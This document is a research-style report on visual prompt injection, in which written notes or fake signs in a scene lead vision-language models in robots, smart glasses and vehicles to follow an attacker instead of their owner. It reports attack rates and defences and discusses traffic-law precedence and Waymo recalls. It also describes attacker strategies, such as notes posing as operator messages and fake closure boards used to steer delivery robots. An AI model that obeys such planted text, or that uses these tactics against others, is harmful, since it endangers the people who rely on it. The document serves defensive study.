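In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) put text on objects such as whiteboards to make a model describe the scene wrongly, for example by calling an office a library. They used a stricter measure of success, which excluded answers that merely mentioned the text. In virtual offices, homes and suburbs, the attack succeeded in 57% to 67% of cases on average, depending on the models and the camera's route. In real places, it succeeded in 52% of cases with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 56% with GPT-4o-mini. The real-world test used 216 images, but some were blurred, cropped or otherwise altered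 copies of others, so there were fewer independent scenes.

A wrong answer from a wearable device causes harm only if the wearer acts on it, but some wearers may be unable to check it. For *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took more than 200 photographs with smart glasses and tested 12 models. The tasks included directing a visually impaired person to an exit and warning of stairs. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, gave the attacker's answer for every exit and stairs photograph taken in good light within two metres. GPT-4o-mini did so for 27% of the exit photographs and 8% of the stairs photographs. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests about 26 photographs per task, so small differences between models mean little.

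Larger models were often more vulnerable in these tests, which fits CHAI's finding that models that read text better can be easier to attack. Most of the models in all these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. But developers can't assume that a more capable model will be safer.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026), the content of the text mattered most. Three models each received an overhead photograph of a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, along with a command to put a fruit in the blue basket or to follow a sorting rule that had the same result. A printed note lay below the baskets. The researchers tried 20 misleading notes and one harmless one, in three layouts and with three versions of the command. They ran every combination ten times on each model, for 5,670 trials in total.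 The models only produced plans, which no robot arm carried out.

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label on a place or basket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Note posing as a system, operator or safety message | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Note contradicting the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| All misleading notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

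The ranges cover the three versions of the command. Notes with a new sorting rule worked only when the command stated a rule, apparently because the note then had a rule to replace. Plain labels never worked here, although they did in Iranmanesh and Liu's simulation, possibly because the sorting command already named the correct basket, while the household robot had to work out which object was correct.

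In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation referred to the note, so the models had read it and given it priority over the command. When Qwen3-VL-32B resisted an attack, its explanation did not mention the note about 80% of the time. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that this model paid less attention to text, not that it was better at judging whose instructions to follow. If so, it might also miss a genuine warning.

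Chang and colleagues added either misleading instructions or helpful notices, such as a copyright warning, to the pictures in an image-editing test and measured how often models followed each. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions, but it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful notices. It would have scored perfectly on a test that contained only attacks. Most of the models could read the added text when asked to, but the helpful notices still had little effect on their plans.

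### Removing the text or telling the model to ignore it

The most thorough defence is to detect all text in the image and cover it before the model receives the image. In the sorting test by Samarakoon and colleagues, none of the attacks succeeded in 5,400 trials with this defence. Covering the text did not hinder the robot there because it could sort fruit without reading. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the same defence could hinder a robot that has to read warehouse shelves, food packaging or medicine labels.

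Ling and colleagues compared covering all text with covering only text that contained words from a preset list. Using the list preserved more useful signs but stopped fewer attacks, because misleading text doesn't always contain suspicious words. Li and colleagues used a language model to score each piece of text from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be a harmful instruction, then blurred any text that scored above 0.7. For Qwen3-VL-235B, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to 12% in the exit task and 15% in the stairs task. Lowering the threshold would stop more attacks, but it would also blur more genuine signs with a commanding tone, such as "Keep out".

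Developers can also leave the text in the image and instruct the model to treat it as data, not as a command. The results vary widely. In the sorting test, an instruction to ignore text in the scene reduced the attack success rate from 29.4% to 0.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 27.0% to 6.7% for GPT-4o. In Li and Chen's virtual scenes, attack success rates were 63% and 65% without a defence, 49% and 43% with a similar instruction, and 43% and 41% with a more specialised one. The instruction is only more text in the model's input, so it can't guarantee that the model will follow the owner's request.

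Listing the text in an image separately can make a planner more likely to follow misleading instructions. Chang and colleagues used one model call to list all the text and symbols in the picture, then passed the list to the planner. With GPT-4o, the share of misleading instructions the planner followed fell from 8% to 2%, but it rose from 6% to 36% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12% to 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The list makes the text more prominent without showing which parts to trust.

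Li and Chen also asked a model to output a code word whenever an image contained instructions. The model missed every attack and raised a false alarm on 13.9% of clean images. The text in the attack images seems to have made the model ignore the request for the code word as well as the user's request.

### Asking whether the text fits the place and task

Chang and colleagues added a separate judgement step. One model call lists the text in the scene, a second compares that text with the user's request and classifies it as helpful or misleading, and a third makes the plan. The table shows GPT-4o's results on simple added text in the image-editing test.

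| Defence | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 56% |
| Remove every instruction or warning | 0% | 0% |
| Separate judgement | 1% | 99% |

The judgement step greatly reduced both errors, which no filter in the study achieved. In physical examples without this step, a robot arm moved a toy despite a handwritten warning about wet paint, and a driving model ignored a "Road closed" sign and, in another scene, turned right because of an arrow on a billboard. With the step, the systems handled all three situations correctly. These are single demonstrations, and the road scenes were edited photographs. The method also did not generalise fully, since the DeepSeek model still followed only 38% of the helpful notices.

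The texts in the dataset were probably easier to judge than those on a real street. Almost all the helpful texts were warnings or prohibitions, such as a notice that a microwave was out of use. Most of the misleading ones asked for a new action, such as throwing away a credit card. A judge could therefore score well by accepting prohibitions and rejecting new tasks, without considering whether the text was genuine. The results are weak evidence of how well a judge would handle a false prohibition, such as a fake closure sign.

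If the judge labels a text helpful, the planner sets aside the user's request and plans from the text alone, so a wrong judgement can have serious consequences. It would be safer for the planner to keep the request and add the warning as a limit on how to carry it out. The three calls also take longer than one, which matters for a moving vehicle.

### Checking the finished plan

A check after planning can catch an error regardless of how the text caused it. Samarakoon and colleagues sent the image, the original command and the proposed plan to the same model in a fresh conversation, and asked whether the plan followed the command. The attack success rate fell from 27.0% to 4.1% for GPT-4o, from 29.4% to 2.9% for Gemini and from 5.0% to zero for Qwen. The check still used the image with the note in it, which may explain the remaining failures.

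Two of the three versions of the command stated the destination, so ordinary software could have compared "blue" in the command with "green" in the plan. That check would not use an image, so no note could influence it. But it would also reject a justified change of plan, such as avoiding a blue basket that really was broken.

Another kind of check uses geometry. Li and Chen asked a model to look for floating text or objects facing an implausible direction, and to ignore the text on them. The attack still succeeded in 42% and 39% of cases. It succeeded about 50% of the time against a second method, which tested whether the object's position and size changed naturally as the camera moved. A real whiteboard in a sensible place passes both tests, just as a well-made fake sign on a post passes checks for projections.

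It is more useful to apply geometry to the robot's action than to the sign. A robot moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, needs a stopping distance of

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

A robot moving at 1 metre a second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, needs 0.45 metres to stop. A simple controller with a distance sensor can block the robot from moving forward when an obstacle is closer than that, whatever the vision-language model has read. This rule would have prevented the robotic car's collision in the CHAI test. It would not stop a robot from turning down a clear but forbidden street or handing over the wrong medicine, because neither involves a collision.

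Burbano and colleagues also consider authentication, where the robot obeys only instructions whose source it can verify. They argue that this works in a closed group, such as a household whose members the robot knows, but not on a public street or in a disaster area, where a stranger may have a legitimate instruction. The conference slides for *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) add that robots have to read stop signs, and that not all signs stay in one place. A list of approved signs at known positions would therefore leave out temporary ones. Other proposals include training models to resist such text and adapting methods that give mathematical guarantees against altered patches of an image.

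### Why a robot cannot ignore all text

A robot that never obeyed text in the scene would be safe from every attack that relies on a written command. It would also ignore signs such as "Wet floor", "Road closed" and "No entry", which are often posted because the danger isn't visible. A wet floor can look dry to a camera, and a closed road may look clear as far as the next bend. Owners usually don't mention these hazards in their requests, because they don't know about them either.

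Other evidence can replace only some of the missing text. A robot can detect a barrier across a road without reading the board attached to it, but a sign on a door may be the only indication that the room behind it is off limits. The rule also depends too much on whether an authority's signs use words or symbols. A filter that covers words would remove "No entry" but leave the red disc with a white bar, which means the same thing. If the filter also covered symbols, the robot would lose almost every road sign.

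### Letting text restrict but not authorise

A middle course is to let text in the scene forbid actions but never permit new ones. Let A be the set of actions that the owner's request and the robot's fixed safety rules already allow, and let R be the set that the text rules out. The robot may then choose only from

A \ R

which means everything in A that is not in R. This set never contains an action outside A, so no sign can give the robot a new permission. The design in *Handling Unmapped Speed Limit Signs* applies the same idea to speed, since an unmapped sign can lower the mapped limit but not raise it.

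The rule has to cover the robot's beliefs about danger as well as its actions. In the CHAI test, the sign on the hazardous roof only had to make the roof seem safe, not order the drone to land. The robot may therefore use text to add a suspected hazard, but it must not use text to dismiss one that its sensors have found.

Text that forbids stopping also needs special treatment, because it counts as a restriction but obeying it could prevent the robot from taking its safest option. Some genuine signs forbid stopping, for example on railway tracks. A robot can usually obey such a sign by waiting before the tracks until there is room on the other side, while still being able to brake for a person in its way.

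A false label can still cause harm under this rule. If the owner asks for a cup, picking up a cup is already in A, and a false label can make the robot mistake a bottle for a cup. The robot needs to check separately that the object's shape matches its label.

**A fake closure.** The restriction rule limits which actions an attacker can cause, but the attacker can still influence which permitted action the robot chooses. Suppose a delivery robot has two permitted routes to a house, and somebody puts a fake "Road closed" board on the shorter one. The robot takes the longer route, which wastes time but doesn't take it anywhere it wasn't already allowed to go. A second board could stop the delivery altogether. By closing selected streets, the attacker could also steer the robot onto a particular permitted route, perhaps to steal the parcel.

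In a similar case from the sorting test, a note that ruled out the correct basket succeeded in 67% of trials on average across the three models. In one example, GPT-4o responded to such a note by choosing another basket, which the owner had not authorised. Under the restriction rule, the robot would leave the fruit on the table and report the problem. This would still be a false acceptance, but a mistaken pause is easier to correct than fruit in the wrong basket.

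The rule works when a road really is closed and a sign directs traffic right, onto an ordinary public road that the robot may use. The robot excludes the closed road and plans a route through the remaining streets. It may turn right as the sign suggests, but its permission to do so comes from its existing rules.

The detour may require something that is normally forbidden, such as crossing a solid line or driving the wrong way along a one-way street. Because the road ahead is closed and the robot's rules exclude the detour, the robot stops and may block the traffic behind it. More accurate reading would not prevent this false rejection of a genuine instruction.

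| Text in the scene | Obey all text | Ignore all text | Restrict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine "Road closed" | avoids the road | enters the road | avoids the road |
| Fake "Road closed" | loses time | continues correctly | loses time |
| Genuine detour along an ordinary street | follows it | enters the closed road | finds a permitted route |
| Genuine detour across a solid line | follows it | enters the closed road | stops |
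| Fake arrow into a forbidden area | follows it | continues correctly | continues correctly |
| False notice that a hazard is safe | accepts the danger | relies on its sensors | relies on its sensors |

The table's results are for a robot whose only evidence is the text, so a visible barrier could improve those in the "ignore all text" column. The restriction rule's two errors make the robot lose time or stop, while the other two rules can each send it into danger.

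To follow the difficult detour, the robot needs permission from somewhere other than the sign, such as remote assistance staff or the road authority's published record of roadworks. The owner can also grant permission in advance, for example by allowing the robot to cross a solid line at roadworks if it moves at walking speed and its sensors show that the other lane is clear. Traffic law may or may not allow this. With this permission, a fake detour sign could make the robot cross the line, but only at walking speed and into a lane that its sensors had found clear.

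## Which instructions an agent must obey

When a detour sign points across a solid line, the two directives conflict. Traffic law ranks many kinds of directive, and much of that ranking goes back to two treaties concluded in Vienna. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) covers how people must drive. The *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968) covers what signs look like, where they stand and how far they apply. According to the United Nations, at least 78 countries are parties to the traffic convention, but the United States is not. The treaties bind governments, so a vehicle's duties come from the national laws that implement the treaties.

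### The order of precedence

Under the traffic convention, road users must follow signs, lights and markings "even if the said instructions appear to contradict other traffic regulations". Traffic lights take precedence over signs that regulate priority, such as stop signs. Directions from an authorised official take precedence over all of these and over the general rules.

Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, follow the same order and add some detail. The table summarises the version from the government's legal database, Gesetze im Internet.

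| Directive | Takes precedence over |
|---|---|
| Police officer's signal or instruction | everything else |
| Signal from an authorised escort of a large transport | the same, except the police |
| Traffic light | right-of-way rules and priority signs |
| Sign mounted on a vehicle | fixed signs |
| Yellow (temporary) marking | white markings |
| Sign, marking or barrier | general traffic rules |

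The detour sign and the solid line have the same rank, because German law counts markings as traffic signs. The car could lawfully cross the solid line if a police officer or yellow lines directed it to, but this ranking doesn't determine whether it may cross to follow the detour sign.

In Germany, a green light overrides a stop sign but not a no-entry sign, because it outranks only rules and signs about right of way. The Austrian provision, as reproduced by the legal information service JUSLINE, gives light and arm signals precedence over traffic signs and markings in general. Read literally, it would let a green light override a no-entry sign, which is presumably not the intention. An engineer who copied the order of precedence from that wording could program a vehicle to make this mistake.

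A stored map has no rank in this order. If the map lists 50 km/h and a genuine sign shows 30, the 50 is only a former limit. If the 50 came from the general urban limit, the sign takes precedence over that too. The StVO also requires drivers in towns to expect 30 km/h zones anywhere off the priority roads. A prior that made 30 very unlikely on a German side street would therefore be hard to defend, even if the map listed 50.

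### People who direct traffic

The traffic convention recommends standard meanings for an official's gestures. A raised arm means stop, except for drivers who can no longer stop safely or are already in the junction. In Germany, the same gesture means "wait" for drivers approaching the junction and "clear the junction" for those inside it. The car therefore has to determine whether it is approaching the junction or already in it before it can interpret the gesture.

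When a traffic officer stretches out their arms, traffic whose path would cross the line of the arms must stop. The order remains in force even after the officer lowers their arms, so a car that considered only the current camera image might set off too early. In Germany, the order lasts as long as the officer keeps waving traffic in the same direction or keeps the same basic stance.

The car also has to recognise who may give such orders. The convention requires officials directing traffic to be easy to identify from a distance, by day and by night. Pennsylvania's vehicle code gives the same power to any "appropriately attired person" with authority to direct traffic. It also requires drivers to obey official devices "placed or held" in accordance with the law, which would include a stop sign held by a road worker.

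The Swiss rules, in a copy from the Thurgau cantonal police, go further by requiring drivers to obey staff at roadworks and railway crossings, customs officers, drivers of scheduled services on mountain post roads, and marked members of private traffic services. Drivers must also obey anyone else who signals to avert a danger or resolve a difficult traffic situation. This includes a passer-by waving a torch in front of a collapsed bridge, so a car that obeyed only people in uniform would falsely reject a valid instruction.

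Smirnova and colleagues found that most signs have equivalents abroad. The rules on who may direct traffic seem to vary more, so a developer could reuse most of a sign catalogue in another country but would have to check these rules separately.

Drivers following any of these directives must still avoid hitting people. In Germany, police instructions outrank every other rule but do not release drivers from their duty of care. If an officer waves a car forward and a child runs in front of it, the car has to stop. Under the signs convention, a green light does not allow drivers to enter a junction so congested that they would probably still be in it when the lights change.

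### Temporary signs and how far a sign applies

Under German law, temporary yellow road markings cancel the white ones, although rows of luminous studs count only while they are switched on. A temporary sign on a vehicle overrides fixed signs and applies even while the vehicle is moving.

The rule about vehicles is another reason not to reject every moving sign. A genuine sign on a roadworks vehicle is binding, like a school bus's stop arm, and it outranks every signpost on that stretch of road. The car therefore has to identify what kind of vehicle is carrying the sign.

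Under the signs convention, a prohibition or restriction on an ordinary sign applies from that sign until a contrary sign, or otherwise until the next junction. A temporary 60 sign after a permanent 100 sign therefore overrides the 100 limit, whatever the map lists. But the next permanent 100 sign would cancel the 60 limit, so the road crew has to cover that sign if the lower limit is supposed to continue.

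Some signs cover a larger area than usual. A zone sign applies until a sign marks the exit, a rule that the Tesla in the Belgian test may have missed. A regulatory sign at or just after the town sign applies throughout the built-up area, unless other signs set a different rule for part of it. Authorities can also place a sign before the restriction begins, with a plate showing the distance. A car that ignored the plate would apply the restriction too early.

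Under the convention, a sign applies by default to the whole width of the carriageway. A sign for a single lane normally hangs above that lane or belongs to a special type that shows the lanes. It may also stand at the near edge of the road, but only to confirm a rule that the road markings already make clear. A car can therefore start from the assumption that a plain speed limit sign beside the road, with no lane symbol or arrow, probably applies to all lanes.

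### Doubtful, unofficial and void signs

Many American states have similar rules on obeying signs, based on a model law called the Uniform Vehicle Code. New York's version, the State Senate's *Obedience to and required traffic-control devices*, requires everyone to obey any official device that applies to them, unless an officer directs otherwise. The word "official" matters because a driver usually cannot check who put up a sign.

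California law presumes that a lawful authority put up a sign if it stands roughly where the code would have it, "unless the contrary is established by competent evidence", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. New York also presumes that an official device meets the legal requirements, according to FindLaw's *Obedience to and required traffic-control devices*. A driver can dispute either presumption in court, but needs evidence.

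A driver who misses a sign hidden behind a tree may have a defence. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Traffic Signs, Signals and Markings*, a rule that requires a sign is unenforceable if the sign was out of position or not legible enough for "an ordinarily observant person". It is less clear how a court would apply a standard based on human eyesight to a car with twelve cameras, or to one that had the hidden sign on its map.

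German administrative law treats a traffic sign as an official order to everyone who passes it. Even if the authority should not have issued the order, it generally binds drivers until the authority withdraws it or a court annuls it. It is void only if it has a serious and obvious defect. A sign that a private person puts up without an official order has no legal effect. If a council sets a limit of 30 km/h without sufficient reason, drivers must keep to it but can challenge the decision in court. If a resident puts up an identical sign, nobody has to obey it.

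The two signs look the same from the road. The American presumption concerns evidence and the German rule concerns validity, but both lead to much the same practical advice, which is to obey a sign that looks official and dispute it later. A driver who ignores such a sign risks being wrong about facts that only the authority can confirm.

Governments try to limit the problem by banning lookalikes. Parties to the signs convention must prohibit any board or device that "might be confused with signs or other traffic control devices". Germany bans such objects wherever they could affect traffic, and bans advertising combined with traffic signs. California prohibits unofficial signs that imitate official ones. The stop sign on the school bus billboard seems to be the kind of thing these bans are meant to prevent. A ban gives the authorities grounds to remove a lookalike, but it doesn't help the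 first car that encounters one.

### Who may lawfully put up a sign

Knowing who may place signs can help a car judge whether a sign is genuine. In Germany, traffic authorities decide where signs go, according to the StVO on Gesetze im Internet. Road-building authorities can order restrictions and detours for their own works. At ordinary railway level crossings, only the railway company can regulate traffic with lights, barriers or the crossing sign. Building contractors must submit a sign plan and obtain an official order before they start work.

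A speed limit at planned roadworks should be authorised by an order. If authorities published all such orders promptly, a missing record would be a good reason to doubt the sign. But in an emergency, the police can take temporary measures, and a breakdown crew may put out cones to protect the scene. Cones behind a broken-down lorry can be genuine without appearing in any database, so a missing record is very weak evidence against them.

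Some binding instructions are not posted on signs, so a car that relied entirely on its cameras would miss them. German authorities can announce traffic orders by radio, television, newspaper or other means if public safety requires it and signs are impractical.

Signs can also be unfamiliar. The signs convention lets countries temporarily depart from its rules on certain stretches of road to try out new designs. A sign that matches nothing in the car's catalogue is suspicious, but it may be an official experiment.

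### Surprise is evidence about the sign, not an exemption

A car has to obey a directive if it has read it correctly, if the directive is genuine, and if it applies to the car now. The probability that all three are true is

P(must obey) = P(read correctly) × P(genuine, if read correctly) × P(applies, if genuine and read correctly)

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.90, the result is 83%. Prior knowledge can legitimately affect all three factors.

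There is no fourth factor for whether the rule makes sense. Suppose the car has read the 30 clearly at close range, found the sign's order in the authority's records, and confirmed that the sign faces this road, so that all three factors are close to 1. If the software then reduced the result because the map still lists 50, it would count the sign's disagreement with the map again after better evidence had explained it, and it would treat an old record as a reason to break the law.

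California's legal presumption determines who has to produce evidence in a dispute. It applies however common fake signs are, so engineers still need a realistic estimate of how common they are. The presumption also covers only who placed the sign, not whether the camera read it correctly, so a car can recheck a surprising number and still respect the sign's authority.

### Reasons to defer and reasons to doubt

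The best reason to defer to a surprising sign is that someone at the scene may know about a danger the car cannot detect. Under the signs convention, danger warning signs are for hazards that are "difficult for a driver proceeding with due caution to perceive in time", so a car's failure to detect anything wrong with the road is weak evidence against such a sign.

German law also supports this argument, because it lets authorities put up signs only where special circumstances make them strictly necessary. Drivers are already supposed to follow the general rules. If authorities respect this limit, a sign that contradicts the general rule is there for a reason, and a car that discounted unexpected signs would tend to ignore the most informative ones. Ignoring a genuine closure can also put people at risk, and Waymo has already issued recalls because its robotaxis drove into closed lanes.

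Ignoring a doubtful sign also creates a coordination problem. At a junction with a stop sign, drivers on the main road rely on everyone else to stop. A car that drove on because it judged the sign 40% likely to be fake would endanger them.

The best reason to doubt a sign is that anyone can put one up. Presuming that signs are lawfully placed works well for human drivers partly because a forger gains little by deceiving them. Automated fleets could change this, because one fake sign may have the same effect on every vehicle that runs the same software, and somebody might profit from steering a delivery robot down a particular street. Courts also examine the evidence months later, when a fine can still be repaid if the sign turns out to be void. A car has only a few seconds to decide, and a wrong decision could cause a collision that can't be undone.

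Both arguments are sound, so the right balance depends on the situation. Four features seem to matter most.

A car can judge a sign partly by who could have placed it. A forger would need a lifting platform and a closed motorway to put a sign on an overhead gantry, but only a ladder and a few minutes to put one on an existing post. A handwritten board takes even less equipment and effort. When the materials are cheap, the car needs more support from the surroundings, such as a damaged vehicle behind a row of cones. The directive may still be genuine, since breakdown crews use cheap cones too.

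Letting text restrict a robot but not authorise anything new is a useful default for written commands, and traffic law mostly fits it. A speed limit is a maximum, so a car that doubts a sign raising the limit from 50 to 80 can usually stay at 50 legally. It will hold up the drivers behind, but it has time to look for confirmation. If the car doubts a sign lowering the limit, its only safe choice is to slow down.

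The default fails when an officer waves a car through a red light. The signal is a permission, but the officer outranks the light and road users must obey promptly. The car therefore needs an exception for officials, which an attacker could exploit with a convincing uniform. The car can reduce this risk by checking whether the crossing traffic has stopped and whether its own path is clear, a check the duty of care already requires.

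Whether a car should obey an instruction depends partly on how easily it can undo the result. If the car brakes gently, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h for 500 metres adds 24 seconds to the trip. If the sign was fake, the car can speed up again with little harm done. But if a fake sign sends the car the wrong way onto a motorway slip road, the car may not be able to correct the mistake before somebody is hurt.

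Other road users' behaviour can be more useful as evidence against a directive than for it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of drivers turn back at a genuine closure and 60% at a fake one, because a good fake deceives people too. Drivers are then only 1.5 times as likely to turn back at a genuine closure as at a fake, but four times as likely to drive through a fake as a genuine one. A driver who goes through may, however, be a resident with permission to enter. Other drivers' speeds are much weaker evidence about a speed limit, because many drivers ignore genuine limits. The behaviour of other cars in the same fleet is also weak evidence, because they may share the same error.

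The table applies these features to five cases. The last column is a reasonable starting point when the car has no further evidence.

| Directive | Who could have placed or given it | Effect | If it is false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 30 sign on a 50 road | anyone with a ladder | restricts | a short delay | obey |
| "Road closed" board | almost anyone | restricts | a detour | obey |
| New 80 sign on a 50 road | anyone with a ladder | permits | dangerous speed | stay at 50 and seek confirmation |
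| Officer waving traffic through a red light | anyone with a convincing uniform | permits | possible collision | go once crossing traffic has stopped and the path is clear |
| Handwritten arrow into a one-way street, against the traffic | anyone | permits | head-on collision | do not follow |

The car's default first response depends on the road. On a motorway, braking suddenly from 120 to 30 could cause a rear-end collision, so the car should slow gradually while it checks the sign.

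### Car parks, warehouses, hospitals and homes

Traffic law can apply on private land that is open to the public. The *Allgemeine Verwaltungsvorschrift zur Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (VwV-StVO)* (2001), Germany's administrative rules for applying its road traffic regulations, covers roads with no official public status if the public generally uses them with the owner's consent, typically in a supermarket car park. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, includes devices on private site roads open to public travel in its definition of a traffic control device. A car therefore can't assume that a sign has no force just because it is on private land.

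No treaty ranks the instructions that a robot may encounter inside a warehouse, hospital or home, so developers, owners and site managers have to agree on an order themselves. Traffic law is a helpful model in some respects. Anyone should be able to stop the robot, just as drivers in Switzerland must obey any person who signals to avert a danger. European machinery law also gives a machine's stop control priority over its start controls. Far fewer people should be able to start the robot again or give it a new task.

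Authority over a place is also different from authority over a task. Suppose a courier company's robot brings a parcel to a hospital. The hospital can keep the robot out of a ward because it controls the building, but it can't order the robot to deliver the parcel to someone else, because that decision belongs to the courier company and its customer. If the robot used a single ranking for all instructions, either the company could send it into the ward or any member of the hospital's staff could redirect the parcel, depending on which ranked higher.

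**Warehouses** are the easiest of these places for plausibility checks, because the operator decides where every permanent sign and floor marking goes and can give the robot a complete list. An unlisted permanent sign is therefore much more suspicious than it would be on a public road. But the list won't include a barrier that somebody put up a minute ago around a spill, so the robot should obey unlisted restrictions and report them.

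Hospitals depend more on temporary instructions. A nurse may tape a "Do not enter" notice to a door as soon as a patient needs isolation, before anyone updates the robot's records. The robot should obey the notice even though it is easy to forge, because obeying a fake one only causes a delay, while ignoring a genuine one could spread an infection. If a note asks the robot to take medicine to another room, the robot should first confirm it with an authorised member of staff, even if the note looks more official than the door notice, because the wrong patient might take the medicine before anyone notices.

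Homes have no uniforms or standard signs, and it makes no sense for a robot to presume that a note on a fridge was put there by someone with the authority to instruct it. But the robot can learn to recognise the people who live there, so the owner can give each person different powers. The owner might let a child stop the robot or keep it out of a bedroom, but not send it outside.

Household notes also have no clear expiry. A road restriction generally applies until a contrary sign or the next junction, but "Baby sleeping, keep out" may stay on a door for days after the baby wakes up. The robot can obey the note at first and ask later whether it still applies.

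## Robotaxis that missed or overrode instructions

A vehicle can fail to obey a directive even when its software contains the right order of precedence. Waymo's driverless taxis have passed stopped school buses, driven into closed freeway lanes and mishandled directions from police officers. Most of the detailed evidence comes from recall reports, which a manufacturer must file with NHTSA when it finds a safety defect. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update, and the cars may already have it when the report appears. Waymo writes these reports, so the causes they give are the company's own account.

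All these cases look like false rejections, but they happened in different ways. Some cars did not recognise the directive. Others recognised it but gave priority to something else, so a more accurate camera would not have helped.

### School buses

In the school bus cases described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars clearly overrode a directive they had recognised. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

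The fault came from how two parts of the software interacted. One keeps the car out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses, and the other predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo changed the prediction method in a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the way.

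The feature for making way was not new, but Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release. The fault arose only when the old rule used the new predictions, so each part could have passed its own tests.

Checking whether the prediction was plausible might have prevented some of these cases. A school bus with its stop arm out is not about to drive off, so the software should have used the stop arm to correct its prediction that the bus was waiting for the car to move. Instead, it let a doubtful prediction override a clear signal. This check would not help if the other priority vehicle were, for example, an ambulance behind the car, which might need to get past.

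In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this through its own monitoring, identified the fault in October, and fixed all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, cars no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. The report does not specify whether Waymo also corrected the predictions. It lists 12 citations related to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

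Waymo also points out in the report that the cars could still detect and avoid people while driving past a bus. That does protect people, but a car needs distance to stop. For example, a car at 15 mph that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 5 metres. If a child steps out from in front of the bus 3 metres ahead of the car, the car will hit the child, however good its sensors are. The stop arm is meant to protect children whom an approaching driver cannot see yet.

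A letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passings in that city alone, more than the 12 citations. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about the letter. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving when children usually travel to and from school. According to The Robot Report, five of the 19 passings happened after Waymo had assured the district that a software update would solve the problem. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The two counts measure different things, because not every passing leads to a citation and some of the 19 may have had other causes.

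### Did the school bus fix work?

Waymo vehicles passed more stopped school buses after the fix. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after Waymo finished installing it. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents, which may differ from the fault in the recall. For example, a car that failed to detect a stop arm would need a different repair.

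The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the end of the repair and the start of the query. Suppose NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, 40 in those two months and 60 in the following 12. The rate would have fallen from 20 a month to 5, or to 6 if two months of summer holidays are left out. The real figures could show a smaller improvement or none, and the total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The comparison also depends on the size of the fleet and the number of school buses it met.

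Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. That is consistent with a falling rate, but it is weaker evidence than a count of passings, because a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and the authorities act on it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has filed two recalls over closed freeway lanes. The first is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from June. The second is recall 26E086, from November, which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes. The table shows the entries that they count. (The June filing also mentions "other events" without describing them.)

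| Dates in 2026 | Entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | restricted freeway driving until it had taken operational measures |
| 18 May | 7 | restricted freeway driving the next day and installed new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | installed a further update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | suspended freeway trips and filed the second recall |

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs.

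The roadworks were planned in advance, so the cars could have been given an estimate of how likely each ramp was to be closed. Suppose a car's camera picks up a faint image of a sign, and such an image is five times as likely at a closed ramp as at an open one. If the car assumes that one ramp in a thousand is closed, the image raises the chance of a closure to only about 0.5%. If a schedule of roadworks makes a closure 80% likely tonight, the same image raises the chance to 95%. Even without the image, an 80% chance of a closure would be a good reason to take another route. The car would sometimes make an unnecessary detour because the crew had cancelled the work, but that would do little harm.

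In May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area left an open lane and drove between cones into the closed lane beside it. Waymo says the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo does not specify in its filing which cause applied to which car or what the other hazards were.

Cones placed 20 metres apart leave gaps of about four car lengths, which a planner that considered only free space would treat as openings. A car that has recognised the closure might still be right to drive through a gap to avoid a crash, but if it is only behind a slow lorry, it should brake and stay in its lane. The planner therefore has to penalise crossing the line of cones heavily enough that the car does so only in an emergency.

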